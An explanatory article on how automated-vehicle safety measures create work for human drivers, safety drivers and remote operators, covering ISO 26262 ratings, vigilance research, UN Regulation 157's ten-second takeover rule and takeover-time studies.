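# Automated vehicle safety measures and the demands they place on human operators

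## How safety measures in automated vehicles make work for people

An automated vehicle is a road vehicle that can take over some or all of the steering, braking and accelerating from a human driver. SAE International, an engineering society that writes standards for the car industry, sorts these vehicles on a scale from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car drives itself anywhere). Across most of that scale, the car and a person share the work. Even cars with nobody at the wheel usually have staff in a distant office who can help them.

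Many safety measures for automated vehicles work by giving a person more to do. A camera detects that a driver has looked away, a chime sounds, and the driver has to respond. A company testing a new system puts an employee behind the wheel. A driverless taxi stops at a confusing road closure and sends a question to a remote worker. These measures remove some risk, but they also create tasks that people do badly under certain conditions, such as watching for hours while nothing happens or taking the wheel within seconds of reading a message. Whether a measure improves safety overall depends on how much it reduces the danger from the automation and how well people do the added work.

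### Levels of automation and the people they depend on

| Level | What the car does | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, as adaptive cruise control does | Do the rest of the driving and watch the road |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed | Watch the road throughout and correct the car at once if needed |
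| 3, conditional automation | Drives itself under set conditions | Take over when asked; looking away is allowed until then |
| 4, driverless operation | Drives itself within set conditions and reaches a safe stop without a person's help | Nothing, inside those conditions |
| 5 | Drives itself everywhere | Nothing |

A system's operational design domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its makers designed it. When a Level 3 car nears the edge of that domain, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. If neither the car nor a person can continue the drive, the car may perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it brings itself to a safe stop. A Level 4 car must be able to do this without human help.

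A driver's duty changes most between Levels 2 and 3, but the change is hard to notice while driving because the car steers itself at both levels. *Considering human/machine interactions* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf) cites truck drivers who used Level 2 features as though they were Level 3 and let their attention lapse.

An operator is any person on whom the safety of an automated vehicle depends. One example is the driver of a private car, whose duties are listed in the table. A safety driver is paid to ride in a test or service vehicle and must intervene if the automation fails. The task resembles that of a Level 2 driver, except that the system may be a prototype with unknown faults and the safety driver must watch it for a whole shift. A remote worker does the job from outside the car. In remote assistance, the worker answers a question or suggests a path while the car continues to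 control its own motion. In remote driving, the worker steers, brakes and accelerates the car directly.

These jobs differ in what the operator is answerable for and what the operator can physically do. Merat and Louw (2020), in *Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control*, call these responsibility and authority, following earlier work by Flemisch and colleagues. A Level 2 driver has both, but a remote assistant may be responsible for giving the right answer without being able to brake the vehicle if the answer is wrong.

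### How engineers count on the driver

Car engineers relied on drivers to prevent harm before cars were automated, and they account for this in their calculations. ISO 26262, an international standard published in 2011 and revised in 2018, sets out how manufacturers should deal with malfunctions in a car's electronics. Engineers assign three grades to each hazard that a malfunction could cause. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure, from E0 to E4, is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous. Controllability, from C0 to C3, is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time. An annex to the standard says that at least 99% of drivers should be able to avoid the harm at C1, at least 90% at C2, and fewer than 90% at C3.

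The grades together determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A to D. The level governs how rigorously the manufacturer must design and check the equipment, with D the strictest. Hazards below A need only ordinary quality management. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut based on the sum of the three numbers. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower, or a zero in any grade, means no ASIL.

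If a malfunction could kill (S3) in a situation that cars meet every day (E4), and engineers judge it difficult or impossible to control (C3), the ratings add up to 10 and the equipment must meet level D. If they judge it C2, level C is enough, and if C1, level B. Confidence in the driver can thus lower the rigour required of the equipment by two levels. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) places some types of unwanted braking, acceleration and self-steering at D, and brake-light outages at B.

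For most of the history of the car, it was reasonable to rely on drivers to control hazards. Monkhouse (2022), in *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes*, traces the idea in car safety to European research projects of the early 1990s, which sorted hazards into five classes of controllability. A later project tested the scheme in vehicle simulations, and the results correlated with ratings that experts had made at their desks. Engineers can also base design limits on how drivers react. In one of Monkhouse's examples, an electronic throttle must never accelerate the car by more than 1.5 metres per second squared beyond what the driver has asked for, for longer than one second. This limit is based on knowledge of how a driver with a foot on the pedal will respond. The ratings still depend heavily on expert judgement, which Monkhouse considers viable in an industry where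 the controls had hardly changed in a century.

Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) point out in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* that engineers who count on the driver to control a hazard have assumed that the driver is part of the control loop and therefore always aware of the situation. Automation removes the basis for relying on the driver in this way.

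In *Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System*, a 2018 study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Becker, Yount and colleagues applied ISO 26262 to a generic system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane. They rated Level 2 twice, once with an engaged driver and once with a disengaged one, because there were reports of drivers misusing Level 2 systems and conflicting evidence on how quickly distracted drivers respond. One study suggested that drivers steer about 0.7 seconds after a warning, while others estimated that they take around ten seconds to return their attention to the road.

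An unexpected loss of lane centring was rated B when the driver was engaged and D when the driver was disengaged, the same rating as at automation Levels 3, 4 and 5. A steering correction that was too strong was rated D in every case. Since only a controllability rating of C3 can produce a D, the analysts evidently expected that too few drivers would catch such an error even if they were watching.

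The study also includes a safety measure that creates a hazard. The analysts assumed that the system switches itself off when it detects that the driver is no longer attentive. This prevents an inattentive driver from using the system, but when it switches off, it may leave neither the driver nor the system controlling the car's position in the lane.

From Level 3 upwards, engineers can rely little on the driver's ability to control the vehicle when they rate hazards. *On the Application of ISO 26262* expects the controllability rating to rise to C3 in general, because the person on board may be unable to control the vehicle. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) reports that parts carried over from older cars inherit stricter requirements than they were designed for, and engineers must analyse them again.

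Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) argue in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* that the classes assume an attentive driver and so cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5. They propose grading "transferability" instead, the car's ability to pass control to a fallback mechanism and reach a safe state before the fault causes harm. They also want manufacturers to report the gap between the fallback they designed and the one the car can achieve in a given scene, since a car built to pull onto the shoulder cannot do so when the shoulder is blocked. Their scheme still accounts for people through a companion measure, predictability, which concerns how well pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers can anticipate the car before they must commit to a response.

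### Misuse that designers can foresee

A car can be dangerous even when every component works. For example, low sun can dazzle a camera, or a driver can trust the car with a junction that it cannot handle. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers such cases. ISO (2022) states in its introduction that acceptable safety requires attention to hazards from both failures and insufficient specification or performance. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) lists the limits of sensors and machine-learning components, and foreseeable misuse by a human operator, among the causes the standard addresses.

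Misuse here means use that the manufacturer did not intend, and does not imply bad faith. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (Patel, Jung and Cakir, 2025) takes two causes of misuse from an annex of the standard and builds them into a highway scenario in which the lane markings are missing and the car asks the driver to take over during a lane change. A driver who misperceives the scene takes over late, while one who perceives it correctly but makes the wrong decision takes over and steers too little. The team added a combined sound and screen alert to its simulator to counter both errors but did not evaluate whether the alert helped.

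In *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers*, Becker, Brewer and Yount (2020) applied the 2019 forerunner of the standard to a hypothetical Level 3 highway system. They found 22 potential triggers of danger in foreseeable misuse and 59 in sensors, algorithms and other system limits. The experts they interviewed excluded deliberate abuse from the analysis, such as fixing an object to the steering wheel to fool a sensor that checks for hands, or knowingly ignoring a takeover request.

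That line determines what an engineer must plan for, but it doesn't protect other people on the road, who are in equal danger from a driver who has cheated the sensor and one who is daydreaming. The standard also doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable. Burton and McDermid note that it gives no guidance on setting numerical criteria for how many unknown triggers may remain once the car is in use.

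### Why people watch poorly

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about industrial process control that driving researchers still build on. Bainbridge observed that designers tend to see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but leave them the tasks that the designers could not work out how to automate. The remaining work is mostly monitoring, plus taking over when something goes wrong. People are poor at monitoring. To take over, they need skills that fade without practice and an understanding of the current situation that they have not been keeping up. They also have to take over in abnormal conditions, when the task is harder than usual. Better automation makes this worse because operators get even less practice.

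Monkhouse finds the same pattern even in a modest feature like adaptive cruise control, which holds a set distance to the car ahead. Such systems generally cannot brake hard enough for a full emergency stop, so the driver does less pedal work but has to monitor the car ahead and step in when it brakes too sharply for the system. Automating steering may increase the driver's work, because experienced drivers steer with almost no conscious thought but would have to check the automation's steering deliberately.

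Experiments on sustained watching date back to the 1940s, when the British psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. Volunteers watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They missed more double steps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events over time the vigilance decrement. A road is more interesting than a blank dial, which should help the driver. But a good Level 2 system may run for weeks without a failure that matters, whereas Mackworth's volunteers had a signal to detect every few minutes.

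Automation complacency, a different weakness, means checking a system less than its reliability warrants, usually after it has worked well for some time. A person can be complacent while wide awake. In a well-known 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers perform a simulated flight task by hand while an automated system watched the engine gauges. Those whose automation had constant reliability noticed far fewer of its failures than those whose automation alternated between more and less reliable periods. When watching the gauges was the only task, the problem largely went away. The volunteers seem to have directed their attention where they thought it would help most, which was sensible as long as the automation worked.

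Telling people to try harder is therefore a weak remedy. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a case study of computer aids in health care in which operators made automation-induced errors even when they stayed vigilant, followed the instructions and said they distrusted the technology.

The same authors give two reasons why a safety driver may become less effective as a test programme succeeds. The first is habit. As interventions become rare, the driver grows less vigilant and takes an odd movement of the car for another false alarm. The second would apply even to a driver who never tired. Safety drivers report the errors they can spot and engineers correct them, so the remaining errors are increasingly ones that a safety driver finds hard to see or deal with.

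Too little work can impair performance. Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little, so an underloaded driver has less attention available when demand suddenly rises. Nobody can observe this capacity directly, and fatigue or distraction could account for some of the same behaviour, but the practical result for safety is similar. Halin, Devue and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *DEV*, collect findings that monotonous surroundings tire drivers, complex ones overload them, and some features relieve drivers of so much work that they disengage from the task.

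Merat and Louw describe a simulator experiment on the effects of driver disengagement. Drivers made two trips in which the automation failed silently, with no takeover request. On one trip, meant to represent Level 2, they had to read words on signs above the road, which kept their eyes up. On the other, representing Level 3, they also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear lever. With the additional task, they took longer to regain control and left their lane more often, and after the failure their eyes moved erratically between the road and the dashboard. The comparison probably makes Level 2 look better than it is, because real roads do not have a steady series of signs that a driver must read aloud or report.

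### Measuring workload

Workload is how much of a person's capacity a task takes. Researchers cannot measure it directly, so they use several proxies, each of which misses something.

The most common questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which dates from the 1980s. After a task, the person rates its mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, and how well it went. The ratings are combined into a score from 0 to 100. The questionnaire is cheap and captures how the work felt. But because the ratings cover the whole task, three seconds of panic in a forty-minute drive may barely change the score. People also can't report the strain of dealing with a hazard they never noticed. A low score can seem like a good result even when the person was close to sleep.

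Another method is to add a small secondary task, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. Slow or missed responses suggest that the main task leaves little spare capacity. The method gives a reading every few seconds. But the button task is also work, so it can overload a busy operator. It can also keep a bored one awake, which hides the underload the researcher wanted to find.

Eye and heart measures can be taken without giving the driver an additional task. A camera can record where the eyes point, how often they close and how wide the pupils are. But a driver can look at the road without taking in what is there, and pupils respond more strongly to light than to thought, which is a serious drawback in a moving car. Heart rate tends to rise with mental effort, and its beat-to-beat variation tends to fall. Both also change with movement, emotion and caffeine, and researchers usually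 need at least a minute of data for a stable value, which is longer than a takeover lasts. Driver monitoring systems in production cars rely on some of the same signals and have the same limitations.

Halin and colleagues accept that a driver's available capacity can only be estimated. In one approach they discuss, drivers count as inattentive only if they take in too little information for the situation they are in, whether or not they are drowsy or doing something else. This approach is attractive because it ties attention to what the road requires, but it needs a running estimate of how complex the surroundings are, and the researchers regard how to calculate it as an open question.

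### When a measure moves the risk

Halin and colleagues also give a simple formula for the balance between car and driver. They score from 0 to 1 how far the car falls short of full automation and how far the driver falls short of full readiness, then add the two shortfalls and subtract 1. A positive result means that car and driver together cannot cover the driving task. They acknowledge that the two shortfalls are linked, because more automation may reduce the driver's involvement. An improvement on one side can therefore be partly or wholly lost on the other.

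An invented calculation shows how an improvement can end in a loss. Let the risk be the chance that the system passes a hazard to a person, times the chance that the person then fails to deal with it:

risk = P(system passes a hazard to the person) × P(person fails, given that hazard)

Suppose that on a certain kind of trip, the chance that the system passes a hazard to the operator is 0.02, and the chance that the operator then fails to handle it is 0.10. The risk of a bad outcome is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.0020, or two in a thousand trips. A new measure halves the first chance to 0.01. Because interventions become rarer, the operator pays less attention, and the chance of failure rises to 0.25. The risk is now 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, a quarter higher than before. The measure would have reduced the risk only if the operator's chance of failure had stayed below 0.20.

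The second factor can rise without any change in the person if the remaining hazards are the difficult ones, as Bloomfield and colleagues expect in road testing. It is also harder to estimate, because a company can log every takeover request its cars issue, but a lapse of attention leaves little trace when no hazard occurs. The product of the two factors leaves out severity and the harm people cause by stepping in when they should not. Merat and Louw mention that safety may suffer when a human takes over from a system that was handling the situation.

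The way a safety measure makes a person more likely to fail depends on the kind of work it adds. Level 2 drivers and safety drivers have to watch for long periods with little to do, which makes them prone to the vigilance decrement and to complacency. More reliable automation does not cure either problem and, by Bainbridge's argument, may make both worse.

A sudden takeover creates the opposite problem for a Level 3 driver, whose workload rises from almost nothing to a great deal within seconds. The driver has to work out what is happening before they can respond effectively. How long that takes and how much warning the car gives matter more here than the driver's diligence.

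Frequent warnings are often used to compensate for drivers' failure to monitor the vehicle and the road. These warnings interrupt the driver, and Halin and colleagues note that warning systems may increase a driver's workload. A driver who hears many needless warnings can also learn to silence them by reflex, with a nudge of the wheel or a glance at the road, so the car registers a response even though the driver is still not paying attention.

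Simultaneous requests for help are mainly a problem for remote workers. A small staff can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times, which they mostly do on an ordinary day. But a power cut that knocks out traffic lights across a city gives every car the same problem within minutes. Each request may be as easy to answer as usual, but the cars at the back of the queue stand in the road until a worker is free.

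## Calling back a driver who was allowed to look away: the ten-second rule

A driver using conditional automation may answer email in a motorway traffic jam but has to be ready to drive again within seconds. UN Regulation No. 157 sets the requirements for cars that allow this. It was made under a 1958 agreement in which countries accept one another's vehicle approvals. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to United Nations treaty records. The United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars, is not one of them.

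Since January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has allowed automated driving at up to 130 km/h and automatic lane changes. Its first version capped the speed at 60 km/h, which in practice limited use to traffic jams. The road must exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

Even on such roads, a car can meet roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings that it cannot handle. If it stopped each time, it would endanger other drivers. The regulation therefore requires the car to signal the driver to take over first, and to stop only if the driver does not respond. In December 2021, the German authorities approved the first system under the regulation, Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot.

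### From the first check to the stop

The car must check that the driver is there to take over. It issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, if the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the belt. It must also confirm that the driver is available by at least two separate signs, each detected within the last 30 seconds. These can include blinking, open eyes, a deliberate movement of the head or body, or use of one of the driver's controls. A driver absorbed in a film passes this test, as the regulation intends. If the car cannot confirm two signs, it immediately gives a distinctive warning, and after 15 seconds without a suitable reaction it must issue a takeover request.

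Most requests for the driver to take over should be due to the road or the route. For an event known in advance, such as the driver's exit, the car must issue the request early enough that it could still stop before that point if the driver didn't respond. For an unplanned event or a technical failure, it must issue the request as soon as it detects the problem.

The request begins with a visual signal and a sound or vibration. Any film or game on the car's built-in screen stops immediately. Within four seconds the request must intensify and include something the driver can feel, such as a tug of the seat belt. Meanwhile the car keeps driving. It may slow down but should not stop unless the traffic requires it or a warning jolt of the brakes halts it at very low speed.

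If the driver still has not responded, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, at the earliest ten seconds after the request began. A manufacturer may allow longer. However, after a severe failure the car may begin to stop at once, and if a collision is imminent it must brake or steer clear by itself.

A driver can end the request by steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by looking at the road or the mirrors. The automation then switches off completely, although the car may fade out its steering support gradually. The regulation forbids switching to a lesser mode that keeps steering or controlling speed, which might leave the driver unsure who is doing what.

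During the minimal risk manoeuvre, the car turns on its hazard lights and normally brakes no harder than 4 metres per second squared. It stops in the least dangerous place it can reach. A car approved for more than 60 km/h must be able to change lanes to get there, but traffic or a failure may still force it to stop in its own lane. Drive Pilot also calls the emergency services and unlocks the doors.

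### How far ten seconds goes

The ten-second minimum dates from the 60 km/h version, and the United Nations kept that minimum when it more than doubled the permitted speed. The table shows the distance a car covers if it holds its speed for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared, rounded to the nearest ten metres. The middle row uses the highest speed at which Drive Pilot worked in Germany.

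| Speed | Ten seconds of driving | Braking to a stop | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 170 m | 30 m | 200 m |
| 95 km/h | 260 m | 90 m | 350 m |
| 130 km/h | 360 m | 160 m | 520 m |

At 130 km/h, the car has to request a takeover at least half a kilometre before a planned exit. It cannot give that much warning of a lorry's load lying on the road, which its sensors may detect only a few hundred metres away. The regulation therefore also requires the car to be able to stop short of a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any operating speed.

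A driver who falls asleep may have much longer. If someone dozes off just after giving both signs of availability, and the manufacturer uses the longest intervals allowed, up to 30 seconds can pass before the car detects this, followed by 15 seconds of warning and a ten-second takeover request. The car would have driven itself for 55 seconds, or almost two kilometres at 130 km/h, before it began to stop. That is tolerable only if the automation is still working well, as it normally is when the driver rather than the road has caused the request.

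### Ten seconds against the experiments

Most of the evidence on whether drivers can respond in time comes from simulators. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. Many studies had about 20 participants, and a few had more than 100. In one common set-up, the car drives itself along a motorway until a warning sounds and two crashed vehicles appear in the lane ahead. The team first compared conditions within the same study, then looked for patterns across studies, and then combined both approaches in one statistical model.

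*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on takeovers published up to 2025, reports that the mean of all these averages was 2.72 seconds. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In one experiment near the fast end, people braked for a bright red stop sign after 0.87 seconds. Drivers whose car had given them a 60-second countdown were among the slowest.

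Much of that spread reflects how much time the drivers thought they had. An earlier review by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found that the most common time budgets in experiments were three, four, six and seven seconds, with mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. Drivers evidently use some of any extra time they get, so a slow response may not be the fastest the driver could manage, and a fast one may be rushed.

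By these averages, ten seconds looks generous. Zhang and colleagues cite one review that considered anything under seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver and another that judged ten seconds adequate. In *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, Banks, Shaw and Large describe an experiment with warnings of four, six and eight seconds. Drivers given eight seconds performed about as well as people who had been driving manually throughout.

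Takeover times change when nothing forces the driver to hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied routine handovers without an emergency. Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* reports that the 26 participants, aged 20 to 52, drove a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), with and without another task. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. The typical driver took about four and a half seconds without another task and about six when reading.

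A car that waited only the regulation's minimum time would have started to stop before the slowest of these drivers had taken over. They might have reacted sooner to a vibrating seat or a tug on the seat belt, since the experiment put them under no pressure. But The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports that the requests came at intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, so the participants hardly had time to forget about them, unlike a driver an hour into a film.

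The experiments also differ from the regulation in what happens when time runs out. In many simulator studies, a driver who does nothing hits the obstacle. A car approved under Regulation 157 keeps driving and then stops, so a driver who needs twelve seconds is more likely to interrupt a minimal risk manoeuvre than to crash. The danger is that the car slows sharply or stops in a lane where other drivers don't expect it to, or that the driver grabs the wheel in a hurry to prevent this.

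### Reacting, understanding and steering well

A driver who has touched the controls may still know little about the surrounding traffic. Studies record several moments between the warning and the return to normal driving, and engineers can learn little about one from the average time for another.

Some researchers time the driver's response until the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Liang and colleagues time it until the first deliberate input, which comes later. Experimenters usually define this input as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake more than a tenth of its travel. Liang and colleagues chose it because the time people take to get their hands and feet ready hardly varies between situations and may be largely reflex, while the time to a deliberate action depends more on what the driver has to work out.

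Understanding the traffic takes longer still. In a 2016 simulator study for German insurers, Tobias Vogelpohl and colleagues measured how long it took for 90% of heavily distracted drivers to complete each step. That share of drivers had looked at the road after three or four seconds and switched off the automation after seven or eight, but took 12 to 15 seconds to check a mirror and the speedometer. Most of these drivers would have met a ten-second deadline without yet knowing what was beside or behind them.

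Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter tested situation awareness without any driving in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 people animated road scenes lasting between one and 20 seconds, then asked them to place the surrounding cars on a plan and indicate their relative speeds. Accuracy about positions levelled off in clips of seven to 12 seconds, but accuracy about speeds was still improving at 20. The participants had nothing else to do and knew questions would follow, so drivers putting down a phone probably need at least as long.

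Steering can remain unsteady after the driver has taken over. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues at the University of Leeds studied how people resumed control of a simulated car when the automation switched off at regular intervals and when it switched off because the driver had looked away from the road for too long. Under the regular schedule, drivers looked at the road ahead more consistently and, after a lag of about ten seconds, steered more steadily. In both conditions, though, they needed about 35 to 40 seconds to gain stable control of the car's position in the lane. Banks and colleagues cite this result as a reason to measure the quality of handovers as well as their speed.

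At 130 km/h a car covers about 1.3 kilometres in 35 seconds. The drivers were not out of control for all that time, and somewhat imprecise steering may not matter on a quiet, straight road. It matters more if the reason for the takeover request was narrow lanes at roadworks, where the driver has to steer most precisely just after taking over. The regulation's test of a successful handover cannot detect this problem, because a driver can pass the test by holding the wheel and looking ahead. The automation then switches off whether or not the driver has understood the scene.

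### Why the slowest drivers matter

Most drivers take over in a few seconds, but a minority take much longer. In the 14 studies that reported both a mean and a median takeover time, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 12% higher, because slow responses pulled it up. They also found that times varied more in conditions where the average was slower, so anything that delays the typical driver is likely to delay the slowest drivers by more.

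Suppose, for illustration, that takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a common skewed curve in which the logarithms of the times form a bell shape. Let the median be four seconds and the spread, measured as the standard deviation of the natural logarithms, be 0.5. The share of drivers who need more than ten seconds is then

P(T > 10) = 1 − Φ((ln 10 − ln 4) / 0.5) ≈ 0.033

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve below a given value. About one request in 30 would end in a minimal risk manoeuvre. If an absorbing task raised the median by a single second, to five, the share would be 8.3%, or one in 12. The mean would have risen from about 4.5 to 5.7 seconds and would still look comfortably short of the limit.

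Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, apply the same caution to the analysis of 129 studies. The analysis used averages, so individual drivers could have been far slower, and they point out that collisions come from the outliers. Engineers commonly design for the 90th percentile, the time that nine in ten drivers do not exceed, but if a system issues thousands of requests a day, hundreds of drivers will take longer. Eriksson and Stanton wanted designers to consider the whole range of times for this reason, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

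### What the driver was doing beforehand

In the analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers took over more slowly if they had been holding a device or doing something that occupied their eyes. The regulation covers only some of these distractions, because it requires the car to shut down a film on its own display, but the car can't stop a driver from looking at a phone or a paperback. A driver holding a phone also has to put it down before taking the wheel.

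Zhang and colleagues found that drivers responded more slowly to purely visual requests than to ones with sound or vibration. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues tabulate, people watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual warning alone and 1.88 seconds when it came with a vibration. These results support the regulation's demand for a second kind of signal from the start. They give less support to letting that signal be a sound and waiting up to four seconds to add a physical one.

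Traffic also affects takeover time. In another of the tabulated experiments, younger drivers with no other task took a mean of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Drive Pilot and BMW's rival system both worked on busy roads, but at low speeds, which give a driver more time to recover from a mistake.

Sleep is harder to study because participants have to fall asleep in a laboratory, then wake up and handle a traffic problem. In a 2020 simulator experiment, Johanna Wörle and colleagues found that people took over more slowly and drove worse after waking than when they had stayed awake. People are often groggy for minutes after waking, so a driver can respond to the alarm and still be unfit to drive. Merat and Louw list drowsiness as a likely result of leaving a task to automation for a long time. The regulation's availability check should detect closed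 eyes, but it may miss a tired driver who still blinks and shifts in the seat.

Studies differ on whether older drivers take longer to respond. Zhang and colleagues found no reliable difference between age groups. Among the studies that Liang and colleagues compare, one found that older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, against 3.61 for younger drivers, and another found no significant difference. Volunteers for simulator studies may be fitter and more confident than other people their age, so these results don't show that every older driver will cope equally well.

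Practice helps more reliably. Drivers who had already been through a takeover in the same experiment were faster the next time. Owners of a traffic-jam system would get plenty of practice, because the car hands back control whenever traffic clears. But they would get much less practice with sudden requests after a blocked lane or a sensor fault, and getting used to unhurried handovers might even lead them to expect more time than they have.

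Simulator studies leave some of these questions open because nobody can get hurt, which may make people slower to abandon a task or more willing to risk a sharp swerve. Participants also know that the researchers have probably planned some incident. From records of 1,143 takeovers in four companies' test cars, Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure from the 129 studies. They take this as a sign that real cars and simulators can give quite different results. But the companies employed those test drivers to watch the road and intervene, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly a private driver who was allowed to read would take over.

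### Would a longer warning be better?

A longer warning helps the slow drivers up to a point. Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve as drivers get more time than they need, but worsen if they get much more. Drivers may become less alert while they wait. They may also look up, see nothing wrong, decide the request was a false alarm and go back to what they were doing.

To warn the driver earlier, the car also has to detect problems further ahead. At 130 km/h it travels more than a kilometre in 30 seconds, which is beyond the range of its own sensors. It would have to rely on maps and reports from other vehicles, and some of the roadworks they show will be gone by the time it arrives. Suppose that nine out of ten requests to take over are necessary with a ten-second warning, but only half are with a 30-second one. A driver who meets nine real problems in a month would get one needless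 request with the shorter warning and nine with the longer one. Drivers would learn to ignore the signal, as they do with other needless warnings.

Liang and colleagues propose varying the warning time by predicting how long each driver will need in a given situation and adding a buffer. Someone looking out of the window might get eight seconds and someone typing on a laptop fifteen. This fits the evidence better than a fixed time does, but the predictions are hardest to make for the rare, very slow driver, and an underestimate would take time from the person who needs it most. Regulation 157 would allow a manufacturer to extend the ten seconds in this way but not to shorten them, except after a severe failure.

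A planned exit avoids this compromise because the route determines where the car has to hand over. The car could announce the exit a minute ahead and issue the formal request later, giving the driver time to finish a sentence and look around, with little risk of a false alarm. For the falling load or the failed sensor, which can't be announced in advance, slowing down during the request may be more useful, because it gives the driver more time per metre of road and leaves less speed to lose if nobody responds.

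### Who has control during the stop

Once a minimal risk manoeuvre has begun, the driver may wake up or look up to find the car braking on a motorway with its hazard lights on, and the obvious reaction is to take over. If the car is about to stop in a live lane, the driver may be able to find a better place. But a startled driver may also swerve into another lane without checking it, and the car could prevent a collision by ignoring the steering wheel for a few seconds.

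In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya (2024) examined this problem in four studies at the Technical University of Munich. In the first, people rated different manoeuvres shown on video. The second tested whether allowing or blocking the driver's input reduced the risk of a collision. In the third, a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road, helped drivers decide what to do. The fourth considered the manoeuvre from the perspective of other motorists who had to deal with the slowing car.

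Drivers in the studies often preferred a different manoeuvre from the one the car performed, which Karakaya identifies as the main reason they intervened. Support based on the traffic in neighbouring lanes could reduce the collision risk in some circumstances. A car that shows where it will stop and whether the next lane is free might therefore avoid part of the conflict without locking the driver out of the controls. Blocking the driver's input deals only with the result of the disagreement, and it would also stop a driver who had correctly noticed something the car had failed to detect.

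Existing rules differ on when a driver can override the automation. Under a framework from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, the driver should always be able to override continuous automation. The SAE standard that defines the automation levels lets designers make Level 4 and 5 cars refuse a takeover if this reduces the risk of a crash. Regulation 157 falls between the two. The driver can end the manoeuvre, but how much steering this takes depends on whether the car classifies the driver as attentive, and the car may weaken or suppress an input that would cause an imminent collision.

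Merat and Louw raise a harder case, in which an impaired driver asks for control from a system that is working properly. They suggest that drivers should have less authority to take over the longer the automation has been driving. Their reason is sound, since awareness of the road fades with time, but time spent in automated driving is a poor measure of an individual driver's condition. An alert driver could have less authority after an hour than a drowsy one has after five minutes.

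### Where drivers can still buy it

Conditional automation is legal in more places than it is sold. In February 2026, heise online's *Autonomous Driving* reported that only Mercedes and BMW offered it in Germany, on a few expensive models. Both companies have since left it off their revised flagship saloons.

In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only on certain motorways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight and at up to 40 mph (64 km/h), according to TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. American customers paid for the equipment and then, according to InsideEVs, $2,500 a year to use it. Mercedes told WardsAuto that it had reassessed the value to customers and the difficulty of getting approval state by state.

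BMW launched its Personal Pilot L3 in 2024 and dropped it when it revised the 7 Series in spring 2026. The system cost €6,000, needed expensive laser sensors and worked only up to 60 km/h, according to electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026). BMWBLOG reports that it also didn't work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C, and that BMW said demand had not reached a profitable level. BMW was still developing the technology in November, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, paused its own programme in 2025 before offering it to customers. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Stellantis pauses AutoDrive Level 3 program amid high costs and limited demand* also cites technological challenges.

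Neither Mercedes nor BMW blamed drivers who failed to take over. But the limits that made the systems unattractive also spared drivers the hardest takeovers. A car that does not drive itself in rain, in roadworks or at 130 km/h will make fewer sudden requests to take over, but its driver will have to drive manually for most of a long journey.

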